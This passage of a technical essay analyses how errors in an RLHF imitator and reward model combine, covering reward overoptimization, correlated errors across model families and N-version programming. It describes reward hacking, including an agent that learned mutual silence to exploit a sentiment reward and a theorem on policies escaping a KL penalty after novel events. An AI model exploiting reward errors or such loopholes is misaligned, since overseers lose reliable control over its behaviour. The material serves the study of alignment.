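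They also looked for it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three collections of human-written responses and comparing each fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original's to estimate log(h/π0). The scores ranked human responses above the original model's in nearly every held-out pair, so they capture something about how people write. But they agreed only weakly with people's choices in three preference datasets (HH-RLHF, WebGPT and SHP), and among responses of similar length, agreement fell to chance or reversed.

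This counts against a systematic cancellation, but it does not measure ρ, because people's choices reflect both true reward and error, and the test cannot separate them. The test's reference model had also already been through preference training, so some of what it overproduces may be what earlier annotators liked.

In a second set of experiments, Yuan and colleagues trained models on pairs in which people had written both responses. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When the models had first been fitted to those human responses, DPO moved the generated text away from human text in all four combinations of model and dataset. When DPO started from the unmodified models, it moved the text closer in three of the four. This suggests that the same preferences can move one policy's text away from human text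 and another's closer to it, depending on w. The comparison is confounded, because the pairs also served as examples of human writing, and the likelihood that the models gave to unseen human responses fell with both starting points.

The opposite of cancellation is a reward model that overrates whatever the imitator finds probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the learned reward as true reward plus α · log π0(y), on the hypothesis that annotators prefer text that feels familiar. Putting this into the formula for the optimized policy gives

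π̂(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r*(y)/β).

The reward error acts as an exponent on the imitator's probabilities. For example, people might tell two equally good jokes equally often, while the imitator gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. With a perfect reward model, the optimized policy keeps that split. With α = β, the odds are squared and the policy gives the favored joke 69%. With α = 5β, it gives that joke 92%.

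*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, using 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct. These estimates support a positive α, but they cannot be used directly in the exponent because they come from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

### How often a behavior appears

The product form compares the policy with an ideal that nobody can observe. A related identity compares it with the imitator and contains only quantities one can measure. Let g(y) be any bounded property of an output, for instance 1 if the response contains a made-up citation and 0 if it doesn't. Then

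E_π̂[g] − E_π0[g] = Cov_π0( g, exp(r̂/β) ) / Z,

as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove (their β is the inverse of the one used here). The change in a behavior's frequency is its covariance, over the imitator's outputs, with the exponential reward weight, divided by the normalizer. The proof takes two lines: E_π̂[g] is E_π0[g · exp(r̂/β)]/Z by definition, and Z is the average of exp(r̂/β), so subtracting E_π0[g] leaves a covariance over Z.

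For a behavior that is either present or absent, and that the imitator shows with probability p, the change becomes

p · (1 − p) · (m1 − m0) / Z,

where m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(r̂/β) over responses with and without the behavior. For region B this is 0.01 × 0.99 × 99 / 1.99, or 49 percentage points, which takes B from 1% to 50%. The imitator's error enters through p. When a behavior is rare and stays rare, an imitator that overproduces it tenfold also makes the increase about ten times as large.

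The identity contains neither h nor r*, so it does not show whether a behavior becomes more likely because people value it or because both models are wrong about it.

Whether optimization makes a behavior more or less common can also depend on β. Suppose half of the imitator's responses have some behavior. Responses without it always score 1. Responses with it score 0, except that one in a hundred scores 10. Responses with the behavior score lower on average, and at β = 5 its frequency falls from 50% to 47%. But at β = 2 it rises to 60%, and at β = 1 to 99%, because the rare high scores dominate m1. Someone who extrapolated from a trial run with gentle optimization, at β = 5, would wrongly predict that stronger optimization makes the behavior rarer.

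For best-of-N sampling, the corresponding formula is

E_N[g] − E_π0[g] = N · Cov_π0( g, U^(N−1) ),

where E_N is the average over selected responses and U(y) is the share of the imitator's responses that score no higher than y. It requires that the top score be unique. Only the ranking matters here. In the region example, an overestimate of a hundredth of a point would do as much damage as one of 4.6β, because either puts B above everything else.

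*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of the selected response, assuming that no two responses have the same score. Ties within a region that the reward model ranks above all others make no difference here, because the selected response comes from that region whenever at least one of the N responses does. If the imitator gives the region probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When both errors are in B, p is 1%, and N = 69 is enough to select a response from B half of the time. When the errors are in different regions, the overrated region C has p = 0.1%, and the same N selects a response from C 6.7% of the time.

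Beirami and colleagues also prove that log N − (N − 1)/N, which researchers often report as the KL divergence of best-of-N from the imitator, is only an upper bound on that divergence. The bound depends only on N, so it is 3.2 nats for N = 69 in both cases.

### How β changes the result

The weight β acts only on the reward model's error. Lowering it raises exp(e/β) and leaves w as it was. To see the consequence, fix the overestimate at 4.6 points, so that the earlier figures correspond to β = 1:

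| β | exp(e/β) | Errors in one region | Errors in two regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 10 | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 99% | 91% |

The percentages are the optimized policy's total probability on the affected regions. Whether the errors coincide matters most at the intermediate values of β, in the middle of the table. When β is large, the policy stays close to the imitator and the reward error has little effect anywhere. When β is small, the reward error alone is enough to move the policy toward the regions it affects. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the small-β case by comparing any two policies. Their difference in closeness to the base model is fixed, while their difference in average reward is multiplied by 1/β and eventually outweighs it as β shrinks.

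The imitator's error affects how soon the policy fails as β is lowered. An overrated region B takes about half of the policy's probability once the reward model's overestimate e reaches β · log(1/π0(B)), where π0(B) is the probability the imitator gives the region. This threshold is 4.6β if the imitator gives the region 1%, as in the coincident case, and 6.9β if it gives the region 0.1%. If e is 4.6, a developer who gradually lowers β reaches the threshold at β = 1 in the coincident case and at about β = 0.67 in the other.

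The normal case behaves similarly. If the reward error has a standard deviation of τ points, then t = τ/β, and correlation makes the greatest proportional difference when τ/β equals s. With s = τ = 1, moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1 doubles the divergence at β = 1 but raises it only from 50.5 to 60.5 nats at β = 0.1. These figures assume that ρ stays fixed as β changes, which may not hold for real models. The formula uses the correlation under π*, and π* moves toward the best outputs as β falls, unless true reward is constant. The two models' errors may be correlated on those outputs even if they are uncorrelated on ordinary ones.

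Developers often don't fix β. As Kwa and colleagues note, they adjust it during training to keep the KL divergence from the imitator near a target, which narrows the gap between coincident and separate errors. When the errors coincide, the KL divergence at β = 1 is 1.6 nats. If the developer allows the policy with separate errors the same 1.6 nats, β drops to about 0.74 and the affected regions get a third of the probability instead of a tenth. Separating the errors therefore helps less under a fixed KL target than under a fixed β, because the developer lowers β until the divergence reaches the target.

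The size of these factors in deployed systems is largely unknown. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) addresses the reward half of the problem. It analyzes how a systematic shift in annotators' judgements can enter the learned reward and change the relative odds of two responses during policy optimization, but notes that the size of this effect in RLHF systems has yet to be measured. Measuring the product is even harder because it also requires w on the same responses.

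## Why would two separately trained models be wrong in the same places?

In N-version programming, a technique for safety-critical software, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, but they usually don't. Work from the 1980s explains why, and most of that explanation also applies to an imitator and a reward model.

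### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, describe each input x by its difficulty θ(x), the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. Pick two of these programs at random. On any particular input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

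P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var θ.

The first term is what one would get by assuming independence. The second is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose two programmers each write a program without influencing each other. Each program has a 1% chance of failing on an easy input and a 50% chance of failing on a hard one, and 1% of inputs are hard. Each program then fails on an average of 1.49% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.022% of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.26%, about 12 times as many, and nearly all of these are hard inputs. Learning that one program has failed raises the probability that the input is hard from 1% to 34%, and the probability that the other program fails from 1.5% to 17%.

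Errors can be correlated even when the average failure rate is low, because the variance of θ measures the departure from independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on an average of two in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five versions lowers the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, but would lower it by more than five if failures were independent. Getting the rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five.

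Teams can also work by different methods, for example in different programming languages or with different testing procedures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to this case. Each method gets its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. In the example above, if the second method has its own hard 1% of inputs, and these are easy under the first, joint failures drop to 0.0198%, slightly below the 0.0222% expected under independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report one experiment with a negative correlation between methods, but they call it rather contrived. They also warn that a more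 diverse pair can be worse overall if the second method produces much less reliable programs.

### What happened when people tested independence

The best-known test is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every program. The programs that passed then ran on a million random inputs, and any disagreement with a carefully checked reference program on any of 241 outputs counted as a failure.

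Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. That is about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently, and 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed on 71 tests, and two from California failed on all 71 of them.

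About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

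Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, those programs had 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought none of the faults their students' programs shared came from ambiguity.

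Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern with twelve language models on 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Majority votes among three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given.

All three experiments compare joint failures with a baseline that treats every test as equally hard for a given program. This comparison can't separate failures on inputs that are difficult in themselves from failures caused by misconceptions that many programmers share. Eckhardt and Lee's model doesn't separate them either, since a common misconception is one of the things that makes θ large. Redundancy was still useful. In the repetition with coding agents, a vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to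 131. In Knight and Leveson's data, according to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some individual programs.

### Gaps in both datasets

The imitator and the reward model do different jobs, so we need the version of the model with a separate difficulty function for each. For a region of outputs, let θA be the probability that the imitator's frequency there is badly wrong, and θB the probability that the reward model's scores there are badly wrong. The question is whether θA and θB vary together across regions.

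One reason to expect shared errors is that both models have little data in the same places. Suppose the imitator learns from 10,000 demonstrations and the reward model from comparisons of 10,000 other responses, also written by people. A kind of response that makes up 1% of what people write appears about 100 times in each dataset, while one that makes up 0.01% appears about once. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so both models are about ten times as uncertain about the rarer kind. This can happen even if the datasets share no texts or annotators, because both reflect what people usually write.

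Developers can weaken this link by asking annotators to compare the imitator's own outputs. A region that the imitator overproduces tenfold then gets ten times as many comparisons, so the reward model has more data where w is large. In principle, this could make the covariance negative. Comparing the imitator's outputs helps much less with responses that the imitator overproduces but still rarely produces. If people produce something once in ten million responses and the imitator once in 100,000, then w is 100, but 10,000 sampled responses will probably contain no example of it.

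Testing may make the two models' errors more correlated. One of Knight and Leveson's hypotheses is that the faults that programs share are the ones debugging tends to miss. A developer who checks both models on typical prompts will mostly find and fix errors on typical outputs. Both models' remaining errors are then concentrated on rare outputs, even if their errors were more evenly spread before testing.

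### From the same place to the same direction

This doesn't show that the errors have the same sign. The damage occurs when the imitator produces an output too often (w above 1) and the reward model scores it too highly (e above 0). If the reward model were as likely to underrate outputs in a sparse region as to overrate them, one might expect the effects to cancel.

On the imitator's side, the direction comes from caution. The simplest cautious imitator follows Laplace's rule: it adds one imaginary demonstration of each of the K possible outputs to the n real ones and uses the resulting frequencies. For an output with human probability h, the average imitation ratio is then

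E[w] = (n + 1/h) / (n + K),

which is above 1 whenever h is less than 1/K. With 9,000 demonstrations and 1,000 possible outputs, an output that people produce 1% of the time gets an average ratio of 0.91, and one that they produce once in 100,000 times gets 10.9. So the imitator slightly underproduces common outputs and greatly overproduces very rare ones.

An imitator can overproduce even when its statistics are sound. Suppose that in some new situation the data leave a 1% chance that people would do a certain thing one time in ten, and a 99% chance that they would never do it. The right prediction is 0.1%. In 99 of 100 such situations this is too high, and in the remaining one it is a hundred times too low. Overproduction in unfamiliar regions is therefore typical but not universal. It also depends on the imitator allowing for outputs it hasn't seen, since one that copied the raw frequencies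 would give them all a probability of zero.

The reward model's errors can average zero and still do harm, because an error of e multiplies a response's weight in the optimized policy by exp(e/β). An overestimate of 2β multiplies the weight by 7.4, while an underestimate can only shrink it toward zero. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average factor is exp(s²/(2β²)), which is always above 1 and grows quickly with s.

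Take a region with 1% of human outputs, and let all responses have the same true reward. The imitator overproduces the region threefold, and the reward errors have a standard deviation of 2β inside it and 0.3β outside. The average factor is 7.4 inside and 1.05 outside:

| What is different about the region | Its share of the optimized policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| The imitator overproduces it threefold | 3% |
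| The reward model is noisier there | 6.7% |
| Both | 18% |

In this region, the reward model is right on average about the imitator's outputs, but it overrates the optimized policy's outputs by 4β on average because optimization favors outputs that the reward model overrates. The ordinary covariance of w and e under h is zero in this example, but the errors are still dependent because the spread of e is larger where w is larger.

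The calculation assumes that the region contains many responses with separate errors. If the reward model instead misjudges the whole region by a single amount, the region's share is 18% if the model happens to overrate it by 2β and 0.4% if it happens to underrate it by the same amount. A prompt with many such regions would still have some that the reward model overrates, and the policy would move toward those.

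The reward errors may also be biased. Without relevant comparisons, a reward model might give a response a score near the average. Most unusual changes to a good answer make it worse, so an average score would be too high for most of the changed answers. Then e would be positive on average in the regions where w tends to exceed 1, and the ordinary covariance would also be positive. But neural networks don't necessarily extrapolate this way, and an unfamiliar response may just as well get an extreme score.

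### What a cautious imitator permits in a novel situation

Cohen and colleagues study the imitator's side of this problem in isolation. Training the imitator makes KL(h‖π0) small, and the penalty during optimization keeps KL(π‖π0) small. The developer wants KL(π‖h) to be small, meaning that the policy does little that people wouldn't do. They prove in Proposition 1 that the first two don't guarantee this, because for any ε > 0 both can be at most ε while KL(π‖h) is infinite. The two-action example described earlier is the proof.

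Their main theorem says how much room this leaves for a policy that pursues a reward. The imitator in the theorem is an ideal one, based on Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits when written as a program, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Write K(·) for the length of the shortest program that specifies something. Let U be a utility function, E an event that has never happened before, and v any value below the best achievable one. Then once E happens, there is a policy that achieves more than v and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining time, is less than

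[ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d ] · log 2 nats,

where p is the probability that the ideal predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for searching through possible plans. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. That version is also true but looser than what the proof establishes.)

The proof adds a clause to every hypothesis. For each program that predicts how people behave, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the person will pursue U. Since E has never happened, the data fit both programs equally well, and their relative weight is the same as before training. If the clause takes 20 bits, the imitator must assign at least a one-in-a-million chance to people starting to pursue U after E. A policy that makes this switch with certainty therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 13.9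 nats. It can then keep pursuing U indefinitely, because the bound on total divergence doesn't grow with time.

More demonstrations hardly help. They affect the bound only because the events that have never happened tend to be more complicated to describe as the imitator sees more data. Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. A policy can also wait for such an event, since it incurs no KL divergence while it behaves exactly like the imitator. According to Cohen and colleagues, limiting total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes) instead of KL divergence would be worse even with a perfect imitator, because it would make only reward-maximizing actions more likely.

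The theorem supports only limited conclusions about error correlation. It holds for every computable utility function, good or bad, so it can't be used to identify where a learned reward is wrong. The bound is also informative only if U is simple. Written out in full, a reward model with seven billion 16-bit parameters takes 112 billion bits, and a bound that large excludes nothing. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering an agent whose utility is the sum of the rewards it observes. That utility function is very short, and whatever produces the rewards becomes part of the environment. But they then need a separate premise, taken from other work, that behavior with nearly maximal reward is likely to be bad. The term K(v·p) can also be large, although one can choose v to make it smaller, possibly with less reward. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, not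 that training would find it.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, without instruction tuning. The model wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's. Each time the student finished a reply, a separate model (DistilBERT) rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens. The same Mixtral model served as the imitator, and the agent's architecture limited its KL divergence from the imitator to 10 or 20 nats over the whole episode.

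With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one episode. The agent used much of its budget at the beginning to establish mutual silence. After that, the imitator predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more turns. With 10 nats, it could not establish complete silence, but it used almost the whole budget moving toward it.

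In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the unoptimized imitator's teacher above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. When the researchers doubled the episode length without raising the total divergence budget, the 20-nat agent gave empty replies more often, while the 10-nat agent gave them about as often as before. The divergence per token was lower in the longer episodes, so a small divergence per token is not evidence that the behavior has changed little.

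Cohen and colleagues argue that the imitator overproduced silence. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from people's than from the imitator's. Their guess about the training data is reasonable, but nobody checked it by counting such conversations.

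The experiment supports the claims that an imitator assigns too much probability to simple behavior and that reinforcement learning can exploit this. It doesn't test whether the imitator and the reward model are wrong in the same places. DistilBERT did not learn to rate replies from the imitator's training data, and its neutral rating for an empty reply is arguably correct. The flaw was in adding up the ratings, which gave many neutral replies a higher total than a few warm ones.

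### Is simplicity itself a shared cause?

Cohen and colleagues make two claims that could connect the two errors: policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple, and a good imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the first claim, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal.

The argument has to change for a learned reward, because the reward model as a whole is too complicated for the theorem's bound to matter. But its largest errors may come from something simple, such as the preference for long answers that Gao and colleagues describe. "Make the answer as long as possible" takes very few bits to describe. If this rule replaces U in the theorem, the bound becomes small again, and the ideal imitator cannot rule out people suddenly starting to write endless answers. A preference for simple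 explanations would then produce both errors, by leading the reward model to adopt a crude rule that fits its comparisons and by keeping the imitator from ruling out the behavior that the rule overrates. The errors would be in the same place and in the same direction, even if the two models had no data in common.

Some symptoms of overoptimization fit this, such as the repeated text in Lambert's list. But simple failures are also the easiest to correct. Annotators immediately recognize an empty or endlessly repetitive answer as bad, and a few comparisons that include one may be enough to lower the scores of all such answers. An output also doesn't have to be simple to score highly. The KL divergence that Kwa and colleagues report for the best token sequence in their search implies that the imitator gave it a probability of roughly e^(−1,340). No policy with an ordinary KL penalty would produce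 such an output, however highly the reward model scores it.

So simplicity is a plausible common cause of the errors that optimization can reach, but the experiments so far haven't measured it in both models at once. What counts as simple in the theorem depends on the programming language used to write the hypotheses, and the choice of language changes the bound by a constant. In a neural network, it depends on the architecture and on what the network learned in pretraining, so different behaviors might be simple for two networks with different pretraining.

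## Does a shared backbone make the errors more alike, and is that always bad?

A reward model's scores depend largely on what its backbone learned in pretraining when the inputs are unlike its training comparisons. If the imitator has the same backbone, its probabilities also depend on that pretraining, so sharing a backbone could make the two models' errors more alike. But it could also make the reward model more accurate, because it starts with everything the backbone has learned.

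### Love and freedom

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian et al., 2025) scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to a short question. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons but based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading open reward models, base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently two models ranked the tokens.

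Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this is a general pattern. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as success and ability) and communion (relationships, such as love and family). They compared how ten reward models ranked these words in response to 54 phrasings of a prompt asking for the best or the worst thing. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

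The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). For normal distributions, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is moderate, but it also appeared at the top of the ranking, where optimization has the most effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

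This comparison alone can't separate model family from size, because three of the four Gemma-based reward models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The language models themselves provide better evidence. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probability that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each as an answer, and found the same split between agency and communion. The pretrained versions showed it too.

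They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. By the formula for the optimized policy, any model π2 is the result of optimizing another model π1 for the reward β · log(π2/π1), up to a constant. Log-ratios can be enormous for tokens too improbable to affect what either model writes, so the researchers weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. By this measure, "Freedom" most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B, and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, so size does not explain the difference.

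### From shared preferences to shared errors

When the imitator π0 gives an answer a high probability and the reward model r̂ gives it a high score, the KL penalty does little to limit the reward model's influence. But the two models can both be right. If people often answer "freedom" and, on reflection, think it a good answer, an accurate imitator gives it a high probability and an accurate reward model gives it a high score.

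Comparing two model families tells us more, because they can't both be right where they disagree. Write L for the models based on Llama and G for those based on Gemma, and hold both to the same human behavior h and true reward r*. Then

log w_L − log w_G = log π_L − log π_G,

e_L − e_G = r̂_L − r̂_G,

since h cancels in the first line and r* in the second. The right-hand sides contain only quantities that one can measure. The covariance of the two differences is

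[Cov(log w_L, e_L) + Cov(log w_G, e_G)] − [Cov(log w_L, e_G) + Cov(log w_G, e_L)].

If a model family tends to shift an imitator's probabilities and a reward model's scores in the same direction, their errors covary more when both models come from the same family than when they come from different ones. The results for agency and communion words suggest that this happens, since Llama gives agency words both higher probabilities and higher scores than Gemma does.

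Suppose that people would answer "freedom" and "love" equally often and value them equally. The Llama imitator says "freedom" 60% of the time and the Gemma imitator 40%. The Llama-based reward model scores "freedom" half a point higher, and the Gemma-based one scores "love" half a point higher. With β = 0.5, the optimized policy says "freedom" this often:

| | Llama-based reward model | Gemma-based reward model |
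|---|---|---|
| Llama imitator | 80% | 36% |
| Gemma imitator | 64% | 20% |

Policies built from a single family miss the even split by 30 percentage points, and the mixed ones by 14.

This evidence is limited. A positive covariance of the differences shows that errors are more alike within a family than across families, but errors within a family could still be uncorrelated if errors across families were negatively correlated. Any error that both families share cancels out of the differences, along with h and r*. Christian and colleagues also measured ranks of groups of words rather than this covariance, and nearly all of their evidence comes from one-word answers, though the 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns.

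### How much training removes the difference?

A reward model could lose its backbone's preferences during fine-tuning. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. While it narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

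They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset. The gap shrank with more comparisons, and removing most of it took about 100,000. The source of the comparisons made little difference.

Collecting more data does not always close the gap. A third backbone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, started with an even stronger preference for communion words than Gemma, and its gap with the Llama-based model had not narrowed after 106,000 comparisons from the Skywork data. A pair of published reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, also showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a term to the training loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

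The training method may also matter in the controlled runs, which used low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the backbone's influence, or remove it with fewer comparisons.

It is also unclear whether the remaining gap would appear on other kinds of response. Reward models should inherit most from their backbones on responses unlike their training data, and few developers collect comparisons of one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever. Two reward models with different backbones may therefore differ on these answers but agree closely on responses like those in their training data.

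### Do reward models favor their own backbone's text?

There is also evidence from full responses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models with different backbones score responses that eight language models had written to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the responses of their own base model, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models ranked them. This held whichever of two preference datasets the reward models were trained on.

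If a reward model based on Llama ranked Llama's responses highly only because they were good, reward models based on Qwen should rank them just as highly. The Llama-based model ranks them higher, so at least one of the two must be wrong. As with the single words, the test doesn't show which.

One possible explanation is that reward models overrate text that is probable under their backbone. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) reports that language models acting as judges overrate text they assign a high probability, compared with people, whether or not they wrote it. If reward models do the same, their scores contain the term α · log π0(y) that Zhang and colleagues attributed to annotators' preference for familiar text. A shared backbone could contribute to this term even if annotators had no such preference.

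Choosing another company's model may not fully solve the problem. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Sharing a provider or an architecture made errors more similar, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

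Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measure how much more two models' mistakes overlap than would be expected from their accuracies. By this measure, mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and language-model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. These results mostly concern questions with known answers, and neither paper measures imitation ratios. Still, they suggest that two models may make correlated errors even when their backbones are separate.

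### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the backbone in a more controlled way. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

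The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the standard deviation of their accuracies was less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate responses, their choices differed more than half the time. When one reward model picked the best of several candidates, models from the same pretraining run scored its choice higher than models from other runs did. This gap did not disappear at larger model sizes.

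This is the clearest evidence that a shared backbone causes shared reward errors. The five networks had the same architecture and data source, and all the reward models learned from the same comparisons, so only chance differences in pretraining separated the groups. The experiment compared reward models only with each other, so applying the result to an imitator assumes that the same chance differences also influence which outputs the imitator produces too often.

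Combining several reward models into an ensemble helped more when they came from different pretraining runs. Summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with the average of five reward models from different runs beat the unoptimized policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. The summaries were scored by a larger T5 reward model, which may have shared some of the errors because it was trained on the same preference data. The ensembles also did better when a differently trained language model scored the summaries, but its scores showed more overoptimization.

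An ensemble can only partly help, because averaging does not reduce the error that all its models share. Suppose a reward model's error is the sum of three unrelated parts, each with variance 1: one shared by all the models, one from pretraining and one from fine-tuning. A single model then has an error variance of 3. Averaging five models from one pretraining run reduces only the fine-tuning part, leaving a variance of 2.2. Averaging five from different pretraining runs also reduces the pretraining part, leaving 1.4. Adding more runs cannot bring the variance below 1.

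Eisenstein and colleagues found clear examples of errors that every reward model shared:

- For a helpful assistant, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- For summaries trained on human preferences, the length doubled, and so did the longest passage copied from the original.
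- For summaries trained to be factually consistent, the output became shorter and left out more numbers.

Averaging over models from different pretraining runs did not prevent any of this. In the list example, the policy was a version of PaLM 2, another Google model, whose architecture differs from that of the T5 reward models. So the failure did not require the policy and the reward model to share a backbone. It could have come from the preference data, something common to all the T5 models, or both.

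### The case for sharing

Meta started the reward models for Llama 2 from checkpoints of the chat model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that this gives the reward model the chat model's knowledge, and that a mismatch in information could otherwise lead the reward model to favor hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements.

For example, suppose the imitator has learned the date of a treaty but the reward model hasn't. The reward model can't distinguish the right date from a wrong one, so it scores answers by other features, such as confidence and detail. If a wrong answer is more detailed, optimization moves the policy toward the wrong date, even though it had learned the right one. A reward model based on the same checkpoint would at least have the information needed to prevent this.

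A shared backbone doesn't help with facts it never learned. Suppose the imitator's and the reward model's networks each lack 10% of the relevant facts. If the gaps are independent, both networks lack 1% of the facts, and the reward model alone lacks another 9%. With a shared network, the reward model has every fact the imitator has, but both lack the same 10%. When both lack a fact, the imitator is likely to make something up, and the reward model can't recognize it as false. Meta's argument is therefore strongest when the alternative is a reward model that has learned less than the imitator. It supports using a well-informed reward model, which could also have a different backbone.

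Skills as well as values carry over from the backbone. In Malik and colleagues' tests, reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than Llama-based reward models ten times their size. Reward models based on instruction-tuned networks also did better overall than those based on the corresponding pretrained networks.

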